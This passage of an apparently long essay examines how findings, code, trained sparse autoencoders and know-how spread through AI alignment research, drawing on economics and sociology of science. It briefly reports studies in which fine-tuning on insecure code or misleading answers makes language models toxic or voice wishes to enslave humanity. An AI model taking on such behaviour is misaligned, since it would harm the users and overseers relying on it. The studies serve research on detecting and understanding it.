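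Competitors also benefited. Lieberum and colleagues had found that an SAE trained on a base model, which hasn't yet been turned into a chatbot, also works well on the chatbot. OpenAI's researchers cite this as the reason they trained their SAE on the base version of GPT-4o. That SAE led them to the toxic persona ten months after Google DeepMind's release. They didn't use Google's SAEs, which only fit Gemma, so the written finding was more useful to them than the weights. The weights were more useful to the Bonn group. In 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 family, which has up to 27 billion parameters, and an academic group would have struggled to afford to train those SAEs itself.

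Sharing one SAE also makes results easier to compare. Vetter and colleagues used SAEs for Llama and Qwen models that Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had trained in 2025. Since both groups had the same numbered features, they could compare their findings directly, and three of the four Llama features that caused misalignment in the Bonn experiments were on Arditi and Chen's list. Separately trained SAEs would have made this much harder, because SAEs learn different features even when trained on the same data (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). That finding is also a reason for caution, since two groups that share an SAE may agree because its quirks affect both sets of results.

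Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues built SAEBench to give researchers a better way to tell good sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from bad ones. It scores SAEs on several practical tasks as well as on how accurately they rebuild a model's activity. Neuronpedia hosts the benchmark's results alongside features from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others.

Several tests in early 2025 produced poor results for SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared trained models with models with random parameters. A random model has learned nothing, so if its features score as well, a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In February, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that classifiers built on SAE features did not consistently beat simpler ones. Two of its authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel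 Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results with SAEs and said it would give them lower priority.

These results spread quickly, at least in citations. By May, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), a software engineering paper, was citing both Gemma Scope and the February critique. But researchers kept using SAEs. OpenAI's researchers wrote in June that the persona study had made them more optimistic about SAEs and that they had progressed faster with them than with simpler methods. They also admitted that the study was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. Anna Soligo and colleagues, who worked with Turner, found a direction in the model's activity that controls misalignment just by comparing average activity on good and bad answers. So an SAE may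 have been a convenient way to reach the persona result, but probably not the only one.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that introduced them and applied them to its own models. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

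To draw such a graph, researchers first replace some of the model's hard-to-read layers with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activity. They add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong on that prompt and hold the model's attention pattern fixed, so that one feature's effect on the next becomes a simple multiplication. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the effect of feature *s* on feature *t* as

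*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t*. If the Texas feature has activity 3 and its connection to "say Austin" has strength 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Researchers then delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

At first, other groups could read Anthropic's graphs but could not use its code to draw their own. Two months later, in late May, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme released circuit-tracer, an open-source tool that draws such graphs for open-weight models. Neuronpedia added a web interface that requires no programming. Circuit-tracer can use transcoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released earlier. *CodeCircuit* (2026), for example, runs circuit-tracer with these transcoders and a Google model on a single graphics card, and uses the graphs to try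 to tell whether the model's code is correct.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode (the organisation behind Neuronpedia) published a joint report on replications and extensions of the method. Open transcoders, a new version of circuit-tracer, and code for training more transcoders came with it (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The report appeared only five months after the first papers. But the method's inventors helped write it and the other organisations shared the work, so it is clearer evidence of collaboration than of groups benefiting from work they didn't contribute to.

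Later groups have mostly applied the method to new kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the graphs to a model that handles both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to image generators, but its results carried over only partly from one generator to another. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, edits based on the graph still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures. A team at Fudan University has also put a version on Neuronpedia with interpretable attention, addressing one of the biggest gaps in the original method.

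Other researchers have tried to automate the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do it. The second method was tested against only 15 reference graphs, all from Hanna's group, so nobody knows yet how well it works on unfamiliar problems.

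Less work checks the original claims. Outsiders can test whether attribution graphs work on Gemma, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's graphs of its own models. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, could pay to repeat the emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o itself.

### Which channels work best?

The three cases suggest a rough comparison. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these channels side by side.

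| Channel | Speed | Cost of reuse | Ease of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint | Months ahead of the conference version | Cheap to read, often slow to rebuild | Poor without code or data |
| Forum post | Fastest, and suits unfinished work | Low, but details may be missing | Varies a lot |
| Code and data | Immediate if released with the paper, otherwise months | Low if it runs on ordinary hardware | Good, though errors get copied too |
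| Model weights and SAEs | Often later than the paper | Free to download, but needs graphics cards | Very good, since everyone studies the same object |
| Evaluation tools | Slow to build, then quick to apply to new models | Low, apart from model fees | Good for comparing results, poor at exposing a shared blind spot |

Preprints matter because alignment researchers rarely wait for conferences. Wang and colleagues released their persona paper as a preprint in June 2025, and OpenAI had posted a sequel by December, before the conference version came out in 2026.

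Code usually spreads a finding further than a written description does, because it includes the small choices that papers leave out. Released questions and prompts help in the same way. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which studies whether training models against their own beliefs misaligns them, uses 16,073 trivia questions from another group and copies that group's prompts and screening classifier word for word.

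Free tools still take computing resources to use. *CodeCircuit* skips prompts longer than 550 characters because they take too much memory, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features for a similar reason. Groups that want transcoders for a new model must also train them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers academics a library for this and passes the results to circuit-tracer instead of replacing it. This follow-on research is useful because it reduces the resources the next group needs.

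Shared evaluation tools let alignment groups reuse each other's tests. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for testing models. A test in Inspect consists of questions, a procedure for getting answers and a rule for scoring them, so a group can run another group's test on a new model without rewriting it. Building on Inspect saved Anthropic some work when it made Petri, a free tool released in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model plays the user and invents situations, such as a company hiding a fraud, while another rates how the tested model behaved. Petri costs less than human testers, but the groups that use it rely on an AI judge, so they may all miss the same problems.

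Turner's group, Rao and colleagues, and Vetter and colleagues all used the eight questions from Betley's group. Rao's and Vetter's groups both counted an answer as misaligned if an AI judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so their percentages are roughly comparable. OpenAI used a stricter judge and more questions, so its figures are on a different scale. More groups used the questions than repeated the warning about how Betley's group had chosen them. Schreiber and Goldstein replaced them with 240 prompts, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues for measuring eight kinds of behaviour separately. It also found that two of its eight models had lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some bad answers may reflect reduced ability rather than greater malice.

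### Would the same work have happened anyway?

If two groups publish the same idea within weeks, neither can have learned much from the other's paper. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such multiple discoveries are common in science. They limit how much a spillover can be worth. If one group publishes in February and another would have made the same discovery by itself in May, the publication saves the second group at most three months, even if that group spends the next two years building on the result.

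Emergent misalignment was reported in February 2025, and a similar study appeared the same month. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on just 100 misleading trivia answers and tested whether they became toxic on other subjects. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) credits both groups with revealing the effect, although the experiments differ and toxic language is a narrower problem than expressing a wish to enslave humanity. Without the emergent misalignment paper, somebody would probably have noticed the broader effect before long. Both groups fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had only allowed since August 2024, so the timing may be due more to a new product than to any earlier paper.

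Wang and colleagues describe the other June papers, from Turner's, Soligo's and Chua's groups, as concurrent with their own. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that several groups arrived at much the same internal persona by different routes. The groups evidently didn't need each other's results, but they all started from the finding in Betley's February paper, and several used its questions. The simultaneous results are therefore evidence against spillovers among the June papers and for a large one from the February paper.

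"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" came out in September 2023, and Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity", which used the same method, in October. The September paper can't have saved Anthropic more than a few weeks, but older work on sparse coding and on how neural networks store concepts in overlapping ways may have saved both groups years. Counting only citations between the two 2023 papers would miss the influence of that older work.

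Exact copying is better evidence of spillover than similar ideas are, because two groups would not independently write the same 16,073 trivia questions. But copying doesn't show that a group needed what it used. OpenAI could have reused the whole insecure-code dataset but chose to write new answers to the original prompts, so that release probably saved it a few days at most. The Bonn group's SAEs would have been harder to replace. But Arditi and Chen had trained SAEs for other models without Google's help, so without Gemma Scope the Bonn study might have covered two models instead of four.

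On this evidence, spillovers in alignment are probably largest for things that take a lot of work to make but little to copy, such as trained SAEs and well-tested software. A surprising idea can start more research, but another group is also more likely to find it soon. Duplicate discoveries still have some value, because the field has few replications. Soligo's group and OpenAI found similar directions with different methods and models, which made each result more believable.

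Better records would help settle how much time sharing saves. Papers show when a group published its work, but the date it started matters more. If groups released their commit histories along with their code, other researchers could see whether a project began before or after the paper it cites, and how much of the work was already done when that paper appeared.

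## How much knowledge moves only with people?

The Bonn researchers could use Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders without meeting anyone who had trained them. Other research depends more on tacit knowledge, and a group with the paper, the diagrams and the right equipment may still fail to reproduce the result. If much of alignment research depends on tacit knowledge, putting more of it online will help less than having researchers visit each other or change jobs.

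### Seven laboratories and one laser

The classic study of this problem is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which is about a laser. In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much past half that pressure. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

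Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how, and in four of them somebody had moved to another laboratory for an extended period.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the written sources lacked. A circuit diagram shows a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts this heavy object on the bench and runs a wire up to the electrode. The laser doesn't work because the long wire has too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current). Someone who has visited a working laboratory builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct but didn't show that the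 length of the wire mattered.

Often the experts didn't know what mattered either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another group found machining them that precisely impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to others. A second British laboratory had filed the electrodes into rough shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

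Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. University groups worried that larger laboratories would take their ideas, so some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. We therefore can't infer from the failure of the written sources how much of the know-how was impossible to write down. Collins also chose a case that suited his argument, a physical device in a new field.

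People can write down some tacit knowledge later. One article on the laser eventually included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American group that followed it still began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. In another case, Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire, and Collins blames at least part of the delay on a lack of tacit knowledge (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, 2001).

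Alignment researchers can often avoid this problem by copying code. Copying helps less when a group has to do something new, such as training a sparse autoencoder for an unfamiliar model or deciding whether a feature's label is accurate. Work that depends on a company's internal training systems may more closely resemble the laser case, since outsiders can't run the original to see what a working version looks like.

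### When a star scientist dies

Interviews can show that contact helped, but not how much research depends on it. Simple comparisons have a selection problem, since good scientists tend to work with each other. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths, which end a collaboration regardless of how well it was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. According to their 2008 working paper of the same name, they examined 5,267 pairs of an eminent scientist and a co-author on a medical school faculty. They used difference-in-differences, matching each bereaved co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator was still alive. They gave more weight to papers in more frequently cited journals.

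After the star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. A co-author who would otherwise have published 20 papers of equal weight over the next decade would publish 1 to 1.6 fewer. The decline was smaller but still present when the researchers excluded papers written with the star, so the end of that collaboration explains only part of it. The decline took three or four years to become clear, which fits a gradual loss of ideas better than it fits grief, which should have its largest effect at the start.

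A star can also help co-authors get grants or introduce them to useful people. But the loss was no larger when the star had close ties to the committees that award grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, which suggests that this help wasn't the main benefit. The stars' own funding made no clear difference either, but the loss was larger when the star's work was highly cited. Co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12.2% of their output. Co-authors who worked at the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere.

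These results are good evidence that the co-authors lost a source of ideas. They don't show that conversation was the only way to get those ideas, because the star also stopped writing papers that anyone could read. But co-authors who had appeared only in the middle of the author list, where life scientists usually put minor contributors, had no net loss. If the missing papers were the full explanation, these co-authors should have had a loss too, unless they worked on less related topics.

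A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), found that a star scientist's death can help other researchers. It looked at whole subfields instead of individual co-authors. It started with recent papers by 452 stars who died, some suddenly and some after a long illness, and used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same narrow topics. It compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

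Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% in these subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the two changes nearly cancel out or leave a small gain:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the study's estimate for all papers, 5.2%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no earlier work on the topic. They mostly drew on research from outside the subfield, and their contributions were unusually good, judging by citations. The number of non-collaborator papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't increase.

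Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin think that these outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, though the researchers also found signs that fewer newcomers entered when a star's surviving collaborators had influence over funding or publication. A prominent researcher can therefore be very useful to close colleagues and still make a topic less attractive to everyone else. Counting only the benefit to co-authors would overstate what the star contributes to the field.

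### Dismissed professors and relocated laboratories

Tacit knowledge could plausibly spread within a university department, since colleagues can ask each other for help every day. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, tested this using the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, while others lost nobody.

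Waldinger's 2009 draft follows the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. It reports that the government dismissed 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians in 1933 and 1934. Waldinger compared the productivity of scientists who kept their posts in departments with dismissals to that of scientists in departments without any, before and after 1933. Losing local colleagues had no detectable effect on the productivity of the scientists who remained, even when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

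By contrast, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the draft. Scientists whose last joint paper with the dismissed person was more than four years old had no decline. Waldinger could not test the effect on mathematicians because they published together too rarely.

These results apply to scientists who already had contacts. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local professors was very important for doctoral students. That makes sense, because a new student may know nobody outside the department and still has to learn how to do research. So a local expert could be very valuable to someone new to alignment, even if established researchers can get the same help by email.

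Location can matter for established scientists too, because being near other researchers helps them find collaborators. Christian Catalini's 2018 study looked at the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move around the campus for reasons unrelated to their research. Laboratories that became neighbours were several times more likely to start working together, especially if they had been unlikely to find each other before. Existing partners generally kept collaborating after the moves separated them, so scientists evidently need proximity less once they have found a partner.

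These findings fit together because sharing a building, writing papers together and working on similar problems are different kinds of closeness. An established researcher in Berlin who studies lie detection in language models might have an office neighbour who works on robot arms and a main co-author in Toronto who also studies lie detection. She would probably lose little if the neighbour left, but if the co-author left the field, she might lose a source of ideas that she couldn't easily replace. She could still meet her next important co-author because their offices are on the same floor.

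The evidence has some limits. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang note that a university might give extra help to the local colleagues of a star who died, which could hide the harm done by the death. Waldinger studied scientists living under a dictatorship, though he found no sign that changes in funding or in the number of committed Nazis in a department explained his results. Both studies measure publications, so they could miss a colleague's help in preventing a bad experiment or making a paper more accurate.

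### Who connects the alignment field?

Nobody has run a comparable natural experiment in alignment, but two studies have mapped who publishes with whom. Such studies often use betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe write a paper together at an AI company. Chloe then moves to a university and writes a paper with Dev, who writes another with Eli. To calculate Chloe's score, list all the pairs that don't include her:

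| Pair | Shortest route | Through Chloe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada and Ben | Direct | No |
| Ada and Dev | Ada, Chloe, Dev | Yes |
| Ada and Eli | Ada, Chloe, Dev, Eli | Yes |
| Ben and Dev | Ben, Chloe, Dev | Yes |
| Ben and Eli | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli | Yes |
| Dev and Eli | Direct | No |

Chloe is on four of the six routes, so her betweenness is 4/6, or about 0.67. Dev scores 0.5 because the other three can reach Eli only through him. Ada, Ben and Eli score zero. If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction of a route.

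*What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, applies this measure to 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors are linked to one another through chains of joint papers.

The students reduce the weight of each tie when a paper has many authors. If a paper has *n* authors, the tie between any two of them has weight

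1 / √(*n* − 1)

which is 1 for a paper with two authors, 0.5 for one with five and 0.1 for one with 101. The students call this Newman's weighting, but the physicist Mark Newman's original formula divides by *n* − 1 without the square root. The difference matters for big company papers. Each author of the 101-author paper has 100 ties of 0.1, which add up to 10, compared with 1 for an author of a two-person paper. Under Newman's formula both totals would be 1.

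Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities ranked well above them in eigenvector centrality, which scores an institution highly for working with other high-scoring institutions. The students weighted each pair of institutions by ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each on a joint paper. A paper with five authors from each institution has a weight of 3.3, and one with nine from one and one from the other has a weight of 2.3. Papers that a laboratory's staff write by themselves add to its output but don't connect it to other institutions.

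This is a reasonable sign that the frontier laboratories do much of their research in-house. But a laboratory that collaborates little with outsiders can still be a large source of spillovers, as Google DeepMind was with Gemma Scope.

The students also found that people who had listed different affiliations on different papers often connected other authors in the network. They made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career rather than going straight from a doctorate to a company or non-profit. The students describe the field as a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

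The method itself produces part of this result. An author with only one paper in the collection can't have different affiliations on different papers, and always has a betweenness of zero, like Ada and Ben, because all of their co-authors are already linked to each other. The published percentages suggest that most of the authors are in this position. Ten percent of the 1,815 authors is about 181 people, too few to make up 60% of a full quarter of them (454 people). The percentages are consistent if so many authors tie at zero that only about 300 or fewer are above the 75th percentile. A fairer test would compare authors who moved with authors who stayed and had the same number of papers.

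The choice of papers is another problem. The students picked them by hand, starting with landmark papers and then using social media, forums, searches for prominent researchers and four expert reading lists. They wanted to capture what people in the field regard as its core and worried that keyword searches would distort it. But commenters on the post pointed out that 200 papers is very few. One noted that the MATS mentoring programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and another that one paper in the collection, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", has around 5,000 citations.

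The sample could also overstate the importance of universities, because mentoring programmes borrow supervisors from other institutions and their participants may list the university where they are studying. The students agreed that this could explain some of the universities' high ranking and said they would check. Until they do, the finding that laboratories are less central than universities is plausible but fairly weak.

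### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller used a far larger collection, the 6,442 conference papers on safety and ethics described earlier, and limited their author network to people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within the safety or the ethics community. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, fewer than the 21.5% they got when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

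The divide is probably real, but 83.1% likely exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and the same papers create the ties between authors. If two people write about jailbreaks together, the joint paper gives both of them a safety score and also counts as a collaboration within safety. Shuffling the labels doesn't solve this, because it also breaks the connection between an author's label and their papers. Labelling people by their other papers or by the department where they trained would be better.

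It is also unclear how the study counted the 51% of authors in the network who work on both subjects. By the study's definition, a purely safety author can't have written a paper with a purely ethics author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. The 16.9% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore include mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) also combine to give 83.1% if there are only two groups. A field where half of the regular authors use both sets of keywords may be less divided than the headline suggests.

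Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that just 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics communities. Their detailed results give a similar figure for authors instead of papers, with the 5% of authors who have the most ties appearing on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two communities. When the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The concentration therefore comes mainly from the shape of the network, in which a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, rather than from anything particular to safety and ethics.

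### Does a joint paper mean that knowledge moved?

Chloe's betweenness would still be 0.67 if she had never told Dev anything about her work with Ada and Ben. She might have worked on a different topic at the company, or signed an agreement not to discuss that work. Even when two people write a paper together, one may supply the data and the other the analysis without either learning how to do the other's part. Middle authors in the study of star scientists had joint papers with the star but no measurable loss after the star's death, which is a reason not to assume that coauthors learn from each other.

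That study also tested betweenness directly. If central people matter because they carry information between groups, the death of a more central star should do more damage. Co-authors of the most central quarter of stars did lose somewhat more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason not to treat a high betweenness score in an alignment network as proof that someone plays an important role, though it doesn't rule out that central people do.

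Counting joint papers also misses a lot of learning. When Collins searched for papers that cited the original work on the TEA laser, he found only one of the seven British laboratories. He found the others by asking each group who else was building one. In alignment, the work on emergent misalignment spread through datasets, test questions and trained models, often between groups that had never published together. A co-authorship map would show most of those groups as unconnected.

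Tacit knowledge probably spreads better when people change jobs than when they co-author papers, since someone who moves takes their know-how along and can use it every day. Many prominent alignment researchers have changed institutions. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was a doctoral student at Berkeley when it came out in 2016. He later worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two of his co-authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, moved from Google to OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic.

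A move can also leave the old group worse off. If the only person who knows how to train a good sparse autoencoder leaves a university for a company, the company gains a skill that the university loses, and outsiders may hear less about the work. The field gains when the mover teaches new colleagues a skill that the old group still has, so visits and temporary placements may spread know-how with less harm to the old group than permanent moves. Four of the transfers in the laser study were of roughly this kind.

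Researchers could measure this with public records by matching groups that hired somebody experienced in a particular method with similar groups that didn't, then comparing how often each group used the method before and after the hire. Groups often hire people because they already plan to use a method, so job moves for unrelated reasons, such as a visa problem or the closure of an institute, would give more convincing results. Such moves would be rare in a field this small, so it would also help to do what Collins did and ask people who at first failed to replicate a result what finally made it work.

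## Do more participants make a research field faster?

New researchers should speed up a field if it has enough supervisors, computing power and reviewers for them. Otherwise, they may make the field more crowded without making it faster.

### The idea production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula that economists still use to think about this:

new ideas per year = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

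Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the past knowledge they can use, and *δ* is a constant. If the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is below 1, the increase is smaller because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old findings make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

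Suppose funders double the number of alignment researchers. If λ is 0.75, output rises by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68. If λ is 0.5, it rises by a factor of about 1.41. Doubling output would take about 2.5 times as many researchers in the first case and four times as many in the second.

Spillovers work through *A*. Suppose ten equal groups have each produced one unit of findings, with no overlap. A group can use its own unit plus whatever share *s* of the other nine units reaches it, so

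*A* = 1 + 9*s*

Each group has 2.8 units to work with if 20% of the other groups' findings reach it, and 8.2 if 80% do. With φ at 0.5, that increase raises output by a factor of (8.2 / 2.8)^0.5, or about 1.7. In this invented field, better sharing raises output about as much as doubling the number of researchers does when λ is 0.75.

Newcomers can also add to *A*, because other groups can use their findings. If ten more groups join and sharing stays at 20%, each group eventually has 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 units instead of 2.8. This adds another factor of 1.3, on top of the gain from the extra labour. But newcomers start with no findings, so this gain takes time.

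The formula also shows why an influx might have only a temporary effect on growth. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate at which knowledge grows:

*δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1)

If φ is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates, unless *L* keeps rising. A one-off influx of participants therefore speeds up research temporarily but changes little about the long-run growth rate. An economist interested in the next century would care mainly about the long-run rate, while the temporary speed-up matters more to an alignment researcher who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

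### Harder problems and crowded fields

Nobody has estimated λ or φ for alignment, but there is evidence from other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the amount of research that went into various industries, products and firms with how fast they improved. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen by the same factor.

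Duplication alone is unlikely to explain why chips didn't improve faster when the number of researchers rose 18-fold. If φ were exactly 1, growth would have stayed the same only if λ were zero, meaning the extra researchers contributed nothing. With λ at 0.75, they should have raised growth by a factor of 8.7, so the problems must have become about 8.7 times harder. On that reading, adding people was still worthwhile, because chips would have improved much more slowly without them.

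Applying the factor of 18 directly to alignment would be a mistake. Alignment has no measure of progress equivalent to chip density, so nobody can say whether its productivity is rising or falling. It is also a young field, and young fields often still have easy problems left to solve.

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that a field can get so big that new ideas stop getting noticed. Readers with too many papers fall back on the famous ones, and authors learn to present their work as an extension of those. Many new ideas also compete for attention at the same time, so none spreads very far.

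"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in subjects with about 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. In small fields, a paper that became one of the most cited typically took nine years to do so. In the largest fields, such papers took less than a year, which suggests that readers there no longer discover good work gradually.

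Chu and Evans also measured whether papers replace earlier work or extend it. For each paper, the measure counts the later papers that cite only it (*i*), those that cite both it and its references (*j*), and those that cite only its references (*k*):

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the new paper and its references, and twelve cite only the references, *D* is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. A positive score means that more later papers cite the new paper instead of its references than cite both. The first three columns below give Chu and Evans's estimates, and the last column is the product of the first and third.

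| Papers a year | Share with positive *D* | Share in the top 5% for *D* | Number in the top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The share of papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply as a field grows, but their number still rises. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4 if we use papers as a proxy for researchers. The exponent falls from about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase to 0.2 for the second. This is evidence that large fields waste a lot of effort, but it doesn't show that they would progress faster if they shrank.

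Longer reference lists can lower *D* without any change in originality, because a paper with 60 references is more likely than one with 15 to share a reference with a later paper. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

Silva's narrow count of AI safety papers reached 1,282 in a year, near the small end of this range. Alignment by itself is probably too small to have the problem yet. But many alignment researchers read and publish in machine learning, a far larger field where their papers compete for attention.

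### When foreign scientists arrived

Sudden migrations are better evidence of how newcomers affect a field than comparisons between large and small fields, since people tend to join fields that are already doing well. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States, which almost nobody had expected.

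For decades, Soviet and American mathematicians worked separately. The Soviet authorities read letters sent abroad and controlled publication there, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of its mathematicians settled in the United States, alongside more than 29,000 American mathematicians. From 1992 to 2008, the émigrés averaged 27 papers each, compared with 6.8 for the Americans.

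Borjas and Doran scored each American mathematician by how closely their earlier work matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared high and low scorers before and after 1992. The high scorers published less and wrote fewer outstanding papers, and the weaker mathematicians among them more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. If spillovers were the main effect, the high scorers should have gained most, because they could best use the new theorems.

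A mathematician whose subjects matched the Soviet mix perfectly would have lost an estimated 0.13 papers a year, relative to one whose subjects had no correlation with it. Over 17 years this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the American average. But almost nobody was that exposed. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the correlation ranged from about −0.04 to 0.63, so the usual loss was much smaller.

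For the field as a whole, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Based on their earlier records, the Americans would have been expected to publish about 9,480 papers a year from 1992 to 1999. They published about 8,870, and the émigrés added 370. The total of about 9,240 is slightly below the prediction, but within the margin of error. A longer-run calculation gives a small increase, also too small to distinguish from zero. Citations rose slightly, so Borjas and Doran say the new theorems may have been a little more interesting than the ones they replaced.

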